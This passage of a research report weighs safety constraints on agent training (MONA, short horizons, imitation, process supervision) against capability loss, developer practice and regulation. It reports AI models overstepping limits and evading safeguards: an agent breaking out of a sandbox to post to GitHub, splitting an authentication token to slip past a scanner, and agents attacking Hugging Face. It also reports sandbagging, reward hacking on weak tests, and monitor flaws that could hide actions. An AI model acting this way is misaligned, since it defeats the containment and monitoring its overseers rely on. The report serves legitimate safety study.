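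The other proposals risk the same loss. Suppose human professionals would choose such a move one time in 10,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions could then play it at most one time in 100, however highly it ranked the move. A process reviewer, like MONA's overseer, would approve it only after seeing why it might work.

AlphaGo could safely learn a baffling move because the reward in Go is exactly what its developers wanted, a win. When the reward is flawed, a high-scoring strategy that baffles experts may be a discovery, or it may be a bad strategy that scores well because the reward is wrong in unfamiliar situations. Farquhar and colleagues do not think people can reliably notice the problem or tell the two cases apart.

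Whether the constraint does more harm than good depends on how often it blocks good and harmful strategies, and how much is at stake in each case. Suppose ordinary RL would find 100 baffling strategies, 95 good ones worth 1 unit each and 5 harmful ones. If each harmful strategy does 10 units of damage, blocking all 100 loses a net 45 units. If each does 30 units of damage, blocking them all gains a net 55. Farquhar and colleagues think the possible damage from today's systems is limited, which is why they advise against using MONA yet.

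Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome rewards only for tasks that have a reliable check, which would avoid much of the loss in capability. But a single model learns from all its training. OpenAI's o3 came to give more weight to its grader during RL that consisted mostly of short tasks, so exempting checkable tasks from the constraints might bring back some of the risk.

### What training on distant results adds

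Developers rarely test shorter horizons because the standard setting is the longest one. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end of an attempt counts in full for every earlier step.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made one of the few comparisons. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks across several simulated apps. A task might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the others. A program then checks the state of the apps, such as whether the alarm has the right time. An attempt that leaves one alarm wrongly switched on earns 0, the same as one that only reads the list of alarms.

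Their method reruns these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass. Each turn also gets credit for later progress and for the final result, without discounting. They compared this with imitation of recorded attempts, RL on the final result alone, and GiGPO, which uses the same progress rewards but a discount factor of 0.95. The table gives the share of test tasks completed by the smallest model (4 billion parameters) and the largest (35 billion). The harder test set includes apps that did not appear in training.

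| Training | 4B, familiar apps | 4B, harder set | 35B, familiar apps | 35B, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17.8% | 10.7% | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| Imitation of recorded attempts | 19.9% | 10.0% | 49.8% | 31.6% |
| RL on the final result | 66.3% | 46.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| RL on progress, discount of 0.95 | 64.5% | 43.7% | 57.0% | 41.4% |
| RL on progress, no discount | 71.5% | 53.0% | 78.7% | 68.1% |

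A discount of 0.95 shortens the horizon only mildly, since a reward 24 steps away still counts for 29% of its value. With the smallest model, GiGPO did slightly worse than RL that rewards the final result, and with the largest it did much worse. Ma and colleagues attribute its shortfall to the discount. When they discounted the rewards in their own method, the agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks, and the undiscounted version did better at all three model sizes. These figures do not measure how much capability is lost under MONA, which cuts off later rewards entirely but adds an overseer's approval to make up for them.

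The same experiment gives the clearest measurement of the capability lost by relying on imitation. As the models grew, the gap between imitation and RL on the final result narrowed from 46 points to 25 on familiar apps, but it stayed between 35 and 41 points on the harder set. So a larger pretrained model does not obviously make RL unnecessary. However, the agents had only 90 training tasks, and the researchers did not set out to compare training methods with equal compute. A developer who put far more resources into demonstrations might do better with imitation.

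*From Player to Master* (2026) used RL to train a model that keeps a memory to guide an agent through repeated games, with training episodes of either two turns or five. Over ten consecutive games, the model trained on five-turn episodes led to better total performance, and its advantage grew as evidence from earlier games accumulated. The researchers think the longer episodes taught the model to preserve its hypotheses and revise them when the evidence went against them.

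Keeping each training episode within a single session has a safety advantage for agents that pass notes between sessions, but it may make those notes less useful.

A search agent in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also did worse when the researchers reduced how far back training passed credit from later turns. They ran each setting only once, on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training also still used a critic, a component that estimates future reward, so an early turn could gain credit by raising that estimate. The change was therefore not a short horizon in the safety sense.

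Training on long horizons may not teach agents to take better individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on an agent trained on its reward for whole attempts at DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn coding task. That reward rose by 0.331, while the agent's average score for single steps, which was tracked but not used in training, fell by 0.097.

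This may be because the agent learned to combine steps, for example by submitting something rough and repairing it after seeing the errors. Training each step on its own score would miss that gain. The result also fits the Move 37 argument, since a reviewer relying on the step scores would have preferred the agent that achieved less. But a multi-step reward hack could produce the same pattern of rising totals and worse-looking steps, so the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the lost ability is worth having.

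### How much the surrounding software can replace

Current agents struggle with long tasks even after long-horizon training. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a trained agent succeeded in 94.2% of episodes with at most five actions on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but in only 82.6% of those with more than twenty. Giving each action its own credit, instead of spreading credit evenly over the episode, raised success by 0.4 percentage points on the shortest episodes and 5.6 on the longest. These figures come from one training run. Part of the lower success on long episodes may arise because a failing agent often keeps trying until it runs out of steps, which makes its failed episodes long.

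*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. The researchers collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models at web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As tasks got longer, success rates fell, and planning errors and memory failures became the dominant kinds of failure. In one example, an agent asked to change the permissions on certain files changed them on every file, without first working out which ones qualified.

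They conclude that scaling up the underlying models will not be enough, and recommend better planning, memory and control while an agent is running. Some of these fixes, such as software that keeps an explicit list of constraints, need no long-horizon training. A developer who kept to short horizons or imitation could therefore use such scaffolding to recover some of the lost ability.

It is unknown how much capability these constraints remove. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found no controlled comparison that separates the model's contribution from that of the software around it, which they consider the field's most consequential open measurement problem. Papers on coordinating agents and recovering from errors greatly outnumber those on a single agent's basic loop, but this may only mean that software is easier to change than a model. They also report that elaborate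 ways of dividing up a task can make an agent worse, so there is a limit to how much lost capability the surrounding software can recover.

A direct test would be to train one model with a short horizon and a copy of it with a long one, then run both with simple software and with elaborate software. If the elaborate software closed most of the gap, short horizons would reduce capability only a little. If it helped both models equally, the developer would have to accept the full loss of capability.

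### The price of judging every step

Suppose a developer trains the bug-fixing agent on a million episodes of thirty steps. Outcome-based reward requires one million runs of the tests. Process supervision requires 30 million judgements, as does MONA with an approval score for every step. Human reviewers taking a minute per judgement would need 500,000 hours, about 250 years of full-time work for one person. At one cent per judgement, a model could do the work for $300,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

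The compute a reviewer model uses depends on how much it reads. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the reviewer rereads the whole record at every step, it reads 465,000 tokens to judge a 30,000-token episode. A reviewer that reads the record once and scores each step as it goes avoids most of this compute.

Human labels are harder to scale. OpenAI's PRM800K has 800,000 labels for mathematics alone, and Chen and colleagues think no agent project could pay for labelling on that scale for every task. The bug-fixing run would need more than 37 times as many labels as PRM800K. In practice, a developer would have people judge a sample and train a model to score the rest. This saves money, but the scorer makes mistakes, which may be why the agent learned so little from Heath's learned overseer for MONA.

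Some step rewards need no reviewer. The progress rewards in *ProCredit* come from checks that the benchmark already had, and the smallest model scored 4.1 points higher on familiar apps with them than with the best outcome-only method. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines RL on full episodes with RL on single steps because so few complete attempts succeed. On single steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its next tool call exactly matches a known correct call, and 0 otherwise.

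Progress checks measure results, so they would bring back the incentives that MONA is meant to remove. Rewarding the agent for matching a known correct call would suit a short horizon, because that reward does not depend on later results. However, someone must already have the correct call, and the agent gets no reward for finding a better one.

### The dispute over returns to RL compute

A training recipe dominated by pretraining uses less RL compute, so the capability it gives up depends on how much RL compute improves a model. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the improvement is surprisingly small. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer each question, which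 mostly goes into longer chains of thought.

Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the points in both charts lie close to a straight line, and the RL line is about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take twice as many factors of ten, or about 10,000 times as much compute.

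Ord checked this against OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, could match o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 showed a similar saving over o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison adds little evidence.

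RL compares even less favorably with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates by other researchers suggest that this improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much compute at the answering stage. Combining these figures, Ord calculates that RL compute would need to grow about 1,000,000-fold for a jump of the same size.

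Ord attributes RL's success so far to the small amount of compute it started from. If RL added 1% to pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In October, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at the other leading companies that would add little to total compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his preprint from the following month, allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

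The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 10,000-fold figure should be treated with caution, because Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. His preprint had by then reproduced a version of the charts with relative numbers, which answers only part of this objection. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In a study at much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks methods have probably improved considerably since.

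The two sides agree on a good deal. Epoch AI accepts that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL, but adds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of reasoning. Ord similarly notes that RL for the first reasoning models used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but taught them to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

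Ord's rules of thumb can be combined to estimate the price of capping RL. Increasing pretraining by a factor P and RL by a factor R is worth about as much as multiplying the length of the model's reasoning by

P^1.5 × R^0.5

For a fixed training budget, this is largest when a quarter of the compute goes to RL. If RL's returns were twice as steep, which Epoch AI's example makes conceivable, the second exponent would be 1 and the best share for RL would be 40%. The table shows the factor by which a developer would need to increase reasoning tokens to match the best mix.

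| RL's share of training compute | Ord's estimate | RL returns twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 19 |

If Ord is right, a 5% cap on RL would be a fairly mild constraint. The even split between pretraining and RL that the xAI chart suggests for Grok 4 would itself need 1.3 times as many tokens as the best mix, and the capped recipe would be only slightly worse than that. If RL has become much more efficient, the same cap would quadruple the cost of answering each question, and a 1% cap would make most uses too expensive.

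Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices can be used to convert extra token use into a rough delay. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 charged more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a developer who needs 1.6 times as many tokens is two or three months behind an unconstrained rival, and one who needs four times as many is seven to ten months behind.

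This calculation extrapolates Ord's straight lines well beyond the data and assumes that longer reasoning can replace RL. A capped model would fail at the tasks that Epoch AI says only RL makes possible. Part of the fall in prices comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of frontier models. A developer that kept up this way would be using the results of its rivals' RL, which would defeat much of the purpose of the cap.

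### Where the cost is small or negative

An agent trained on outcomes can look more capable than it is when its reward is easy to game. This happened in MONA's coding experiment, where the constraint improved the intended ability.

Benchmarks can hide this difference. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of successful repairs on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs. In 32.67% of them the solution had already appeared in the bug report or its comments, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Removing both kinds cut one leading system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. An agent that wrote sound repairs but never learned to exploit weak tests would score lower on such a benchmark without being worse at fixing software. Measured gains from outcome-based RL may therefore include some skill at passing tests that has no practical value. AppWorld's tests check what changed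 in the apps, which probably leaves less room for this.

RL on outcomes can also harm abilities that the outcome measure does not track. Chen and colleagues mention a study in which RL for search tasks made a model worse at following instructions.

Process supervision also sacrifices little capability on the long-range policy questions Ought has in mind, because a developer has no results to train on. The realistic alternatives are imitating past advice or rewarding some early proxy, such as whether a minister liked the report. Byrnes's doubts about reviewers still apply in full.

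Many tasks fall between these cases. In the bug fix, the project's existing tests are a fairly reliable check that the repair has not broken anything, but they don't check for double discounts. A developer could use the existing tests' results to train all thirty steps, exclude the agent's own test from the outcome reward, and have a reviewer score only that test and the final edit. Each score would be used to train only the step it applies to. This would take two million judgements over a million episodes instead of 30 million, and a weak test at step 6 would no longer make a later reward easier to earn. Nobody has published a trial of this arrangement, and harmful steps could still get past both the existing tests and the reviewer.

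## What developers have done under commercial pressure

Developers make most decisions about training in private. The evidence on whether they have accepted any of these drawbacks comes from company posts, technical reports and remarks by staff, and is easy to overinterpret. A company can express interest in a method and publish experiments on it without ever using it in a product. A company that does use it can usually stop without telling anyone. The table lists these cases separately. It includes Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own agents for it, starting from models that other companies pretrained.

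| Feature | Stated interest | Published research | Released models | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons | Google DeepMind researchers, for future systems | MONA | No known use for agents, and Cursor trains across several sessions | None known |
| Mostly imitation | Individual researchers | Work on imitators and KL limits | RL's share has grown, and one Cursor model used more compute after pretraining than in it | None known |
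| Process supervision | Ought in 2022, Anthropic in 2023 | Experiments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Some rewards for conduct, alongside rewards for results | None known |
| Ungraded reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring experiments | OpenAI's policy, with accidental breaches | A company guideline that OpenAI can change |

### Training horizons

MONA's inventors designed it for future agents whose harmful strategies people might not recognise. They advise against using it on current systems, which they think can do only limited damage. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a released model with MONA or otherwise trains agents one step at a time. Because the inventors recommended waiting, the lack of such statements is weak evidence that developers tried MONA and found its drawbacks too great.

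The advice dates from 2025, and agents have caused more trouble since then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In one evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then uploaded its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

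In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program ran. This closely resembles the MONA researchers' hypothetical ransomware case, in which an agent compresses malicious code to get it past a scanner. OpenAI does not explain how the model came to do this, so the incident cannot show that long-horizon rewards taught the behaviour. The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, so people could still recognise what it was doing. This fits the researchers' view that developers do not need to adopt MONA yet.

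OpenAI suspended its employees' access to the model and extended its safeguards to cover longer periods of work. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long attempts, because it had found that its models did this less well as attempts grew longer. A new monitor reviews the whole record of a session, and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The post does not mention any shortening of the model's training horizon.

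OpenAI monitors whole sessions because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. An overseer who scored one step at a time might approve each half of the split token. MONA would still offer some protection, because the steps that prepared the trick would earn no reward from its eventual success. A developer could use one-step rewards in training and also monitor whole sessions when people use the model.

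Cursor has moved in the opposite direction from MONA. When its Composer agent runs out of room for text, it writes a summary and continues from it. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one training attempt can include several stretches of work joined by such summaries, and the final reward trains every token in the chain. Training therefore reinforces summaries that help later sessions succeed and discourages those that lose vital information. Cursor found that this consistently produced fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens.

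Training on the whole chain loses the safety advantage of keeping each episode within one session. Cursor had a commercial reason to do this, since customers want an agent that can finish large jobs.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of MONA who works on safety at Google DeepMind, said in an interview in June 2026 that RL attempts then lasted a week at most. He thought this would naturally produce models that grab short-term reward, rather than ones with the distant goals that lead to seeking power. A week is still long compared with the bug fix, since an agent taking one action a minute would take 10,080 actions. Shah qualified his remark with "for now", so the limit seems to reflect what developers can currently do rather than a decision to stop there.

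### The share of compute spent on imitation

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) gives the clearest public figure on compute. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. It used more compute for post-training (all training after pretraining) than had gone into pretraining the base model.

By a rough calculation, RL rose from just under 5% of total training compute for Cursor's Composer 1 to about half for Composer 1.5, released a few months later. This assumes that pretraining used 100 units of compute and that post-training of Composer 1.5 used slightly more than 100, nearly all of it RL, which would put Composer 1's RL at about 5 units. A 5% cap on RL would roughly have permitted Composer 1 and ruled out Composer 1.5. Cursor reports that coding ability kept rising as it added RL, most of all on difficult tasks, and concludes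 that it can continue to scale RL with predictable gains.

Cursor is not a typical frontier developer, because it starts from a finished base model, so its own spending goes into later stages, and it needs its models to be good at only one kind of work. There is less public evidence about the large laboratories, and Ord had to rely on a chart from xAI and supposed figures for OpenAI's models. OpenAI refers to its "largest planned frontier RL run" without giving its size. No frontier laboratory appears to have published the RL share of a current model's training, so outsiders could not check whether a laboratory had kept to a cap on that share.

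Companies still add imitation training when it makes RL work better. For Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on mostly code before starting RL. Cursor also tested three amounts of this extra pretraining on a smaller Qwen model, giving each version the same kind of fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. This result gives companies a commercial reason to keep a strong imitation stage, but it also makes adding RL more attractive.

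The Composer 2 researchers also examined whether RL does more than make the model choose more reliably among solutions the imitator could already find. If RL did only that, the average success rate could rise while the best result among several attempts at the same problem stayed flat. Both rose throughout training, and the researchers infer that RL widened the range of problems the model can solve when it tries repeatedly. This does not prove that RL taught entirely new solutions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 8% of the time. Raising the rate to 10% raises that figure to 57%, even if the model could already write the solution before RL.

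### Rewards for conduct

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) lists process-oriented learning as a research area. Anthropic suggested there that limiting training to this kind of learning might be the simplest way to ease many problems with advanced AI, and might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. It also wanted to study mixtures of process and outcome training. Anthropic did not promise to train its products with process-oriented learning, and by 2025 it was training Claude with growing amounts of RL.

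The available accounts describe rewards that mix judgments of outcome and conduct, and that usually apply to a whole attempt. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, describes RL for frontier models as a process in which a model attempts tasks and a reward function scores the attempts. According to Redwood Research, some of OpenAI's graders are language models that read the record of an attempt and produce a score that feeds into the reward. Such a grader can mark an attempt down for bad conduct along the way, but it may also have information about how the attempt ended, so its score can reinforce early steps for their later effects.

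Cursor mainly rewards code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. It also rewards good coding style and communication, and penalizes poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Its staff watch for new habits during RL and sometimes add a reward to correct them. At one stage the model began leaving long reasoning in code comments, and at another it tended to use only the command line.

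A further penalty discourages wasted effort. Cursor combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt into a single measure x, and subtracts

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q control the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points of reward, while going from 96 units to 99 costs only about 0.3. An agent fixing a typo therefore has a strong reason to be quick, and one rebuilding a large program can afford to keep thinking. Thinking tokens count towards x, so training puts pressure on the length of the private reasoning as well as on the work.

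These rewards concern how the agent works, but Cursor chose them because customers notice this conduct. For a similar reason, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language. Programmers will complain about an abandoned to-do list, but not about a weak test that nobody has recognised as weak. Commercial pressure can therefore produce rewards for conduct that customers notice without producing the independent judgement of each step that Ought proposed.

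Researchers are also looking for ways to stop reward hacking while keeping the outcome reward. Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, which uses a monitor to flag attempts that cheat. GRAFT confines what the model learns from those attempts to a designated set of parameters, rather than penalising them, and the developer removes those parameters after training. In experiments, this prevented reward hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. The researchers tested only small models and simple monitors. If GRAFT works at a larger scale, it would be easier to adopt than MONA because developers could keep long horizons and outcome rewards.

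### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two events led OpenAI to interrupt its training in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

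OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that immediately after the Hugging Face attack the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed each run once it was secured. The company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards and looked for evidence of good behaviour at smaller scale. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

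OpenAI also changed its training. It improved its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, trained models to be more honest about what they had done, and worked to reduce the exploitation of faulty rewards and graders. It applied these techniques across more stages of training. None of the changes described in the August post shortens the horizon, limits RL's share of compute, or replaces rewards for results with judgements of individual steps.

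Some of the new spending went to monitoring, a different kind of supervision. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token it writes during the monitored runs, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. A developer willing to use that much compute to watch its agents could probably also run a model that scores their steps. The capability a developer would expect to lose seems a more likely obstacle to process supervision than the compute needed for scoring.

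The second interruption began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that RL and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

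OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the resulting policy of training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI reasons that a model's alignment is less certain during training, so it has to rely more on containment and monitoring then. The policy resembles BoMAI's sealed room, but OpenAI cuts off access to prevent attacks, while Cohen and colleagues sealed the room to remove the reward for gaining power outside it. Under OpenAI's policy, episodes can still be long and outcome rewards still apply.

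Outside reviewers also doubted the monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

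Anthropic interrupted both RL and pretraining. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halting external cyber evaluations. It also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic described the delay as unrelated to any security incident. Delaying pretraining slows capability growth overall, but it postpones the stage that supporters of imitation consider safer and does not by itself reduce the RL that follows.

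### Safety cases and pause pledges

OpenAI has since tried to make its response routine. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation or nuclear power.

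The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists recommended alignment measures. Under the guidelines, developers should use agents and human reviewers to clean up faulty training tasks, tune graders to penalise attempts to hack, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of finished models. The field has not settled whether to penalise hacks. Three weeks later, Hu and colleagues warned that penalties can teach a model to hack in ways a monitor cannot detect.

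卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work. A colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was putting these rules into practice internally when it published them.

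The three proposals could serve as evidence in a safety case, a use they currently lack. A team that has to argue that a training run will not teach multi-step reward hacking could point to a one-step horizon, which removes the incentive by design. A team training on week-long attempts would need other evidence. However, the published measures do not require or reward a one-step horizon, and everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model finished.

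In February 2026, Anthropic softened its voluntary commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework also contained a commitment to pause at the Critical level, and Fortune links the August pause to it. Both companies had committed to stop for a time, but neither had promised to keep a particular feature of training.

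### Why a company acting alone struggles

Suppose two developers each earn 100 when neither accepts a constraint on training. If both accept it, their models are slightly weaker and each earns 95. If only one accepts it, that developer loses customers and earns 65, while its rival earns 130. Suppose also that each developer values the reduction in risk at 10 for each developer that accepts the constraint, including itself. The table shows one developer's earnings plus the value it places on the reduced risk.

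| | The rival accepts | The rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer accepts** | 115 | 75 |
| **The developer refuses** | 140 | 100 |

If both developers accept, each gets 115, and if both refuse, each gets 100. But each developer gains 25 by refusing, whatever its rival does, so each has a reason to refuse. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar difficulty. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also said it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

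A lasting constraint on training sets a developer back more than a pause does. The pauses with known dates or lengths ran from 11 days to six weeks, after which each company could train as before. A 5% cap on RL was roughly estimated to cause a delay of two to ten months, and the delay would last as long as the cap. Investors add to the pressure. Axios, citing The Information, reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor called the warnings credible.

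Competitors would also find it hard to tell whether a company was keeping its promise. The discount factor and the method of scoring each step are set in private code and are not visible in the finished model. An outside inspector with access to the training system could check them, but a competitor or customer could not. A developer that quietly returned to long horizons would therefore gain the advantage while still claiming to keep them short.

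A developer has more reason to accept a constraint if it bears more of the harm its models cause. In the example, an expected loss of more than 25 from lawsuits, fines or lost trust would make accepting the constraint the better choice whatever the rival did. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the damage that Farquhar and colleagues considered limited has begun to reach other people. A constraint can also benefit the developer when reward hacking makes the product worse, as in MONA's coding experiment. Neither gives a developer much incentive to prevent harm that nobody detects.

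### Proposed rules and the objections to them

The most direct proposal to regulate horizons is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI, with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. The article argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind could have an incentive to escape human control, and that testing it would be either dangerous or uninformative, because it could behave well until it could safely stop doing so. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

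A ban would remove the competitive disadvantage if it covered everyone. It would also mean that nobody had to run a powerful long-horizon agent to find out whether it was safe.

One objection is that regulators would struggle to tell which systems the ban covers. A company could train across linked sessions, as Cursor does, while calling each session a separate episode, or it could choose among finished models by their long-run results. Inspectors would need to trace how rewards and selection work throughout the company. Even then, a ban based on how developers train would miss long-term plans that a model picked up from human text.

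The claim about testing is also open to dispute. OpenAI discovered its long-horizon model's bad behaviour through limited internal use, paused access, and built evaluations from what it had seen, which suggests that monitored use can be informative. But that model had stated in its reasoning that it was evading a scanner, whereas Cohen and his co-authors are concerned with agents capable enough to conceal such plans. Astra could underperform undetected when testers asked it to, which makes that concern harder to dismiss. Neither case shows at what level of capability testing would stop working, which a regulator would need to know to set the threshold.

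Another objection to a ban is its cost, since agents that complete long tasks are already a valuable product. The evidence that long horizons produce dangerous goals remains mostly theoretical, and Leike's account of models becoming better behaved while RL was growing would give a legislator some reason to hesitate. A ban limited to agents well above current capability would cost companies less today, but they would have more to lose by the time it took effect.

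The ban would also have to apply to companies that never pretrain a model. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, which another company had pretrained, and added the RL itself. If anyone can get a capable base model, a regulator who watches only the largest pretraining runs would miss the RL stage, where a developer sets the horizon. Controls on the resources for building long-term planners would have to cover strong base models as well as computer chips, which would affect many people who use them for harmless purposes.

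OpenAI's proposals mostly avoid prescribing how developers train. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and wrote that no company could meet the challenge alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also called for international standards, which the company expects to help with collective action problems.

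On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under their plan, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model reliably. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Amodei had presented his own legislative proposals on the pace of frontier AI a few hours earlier.

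OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

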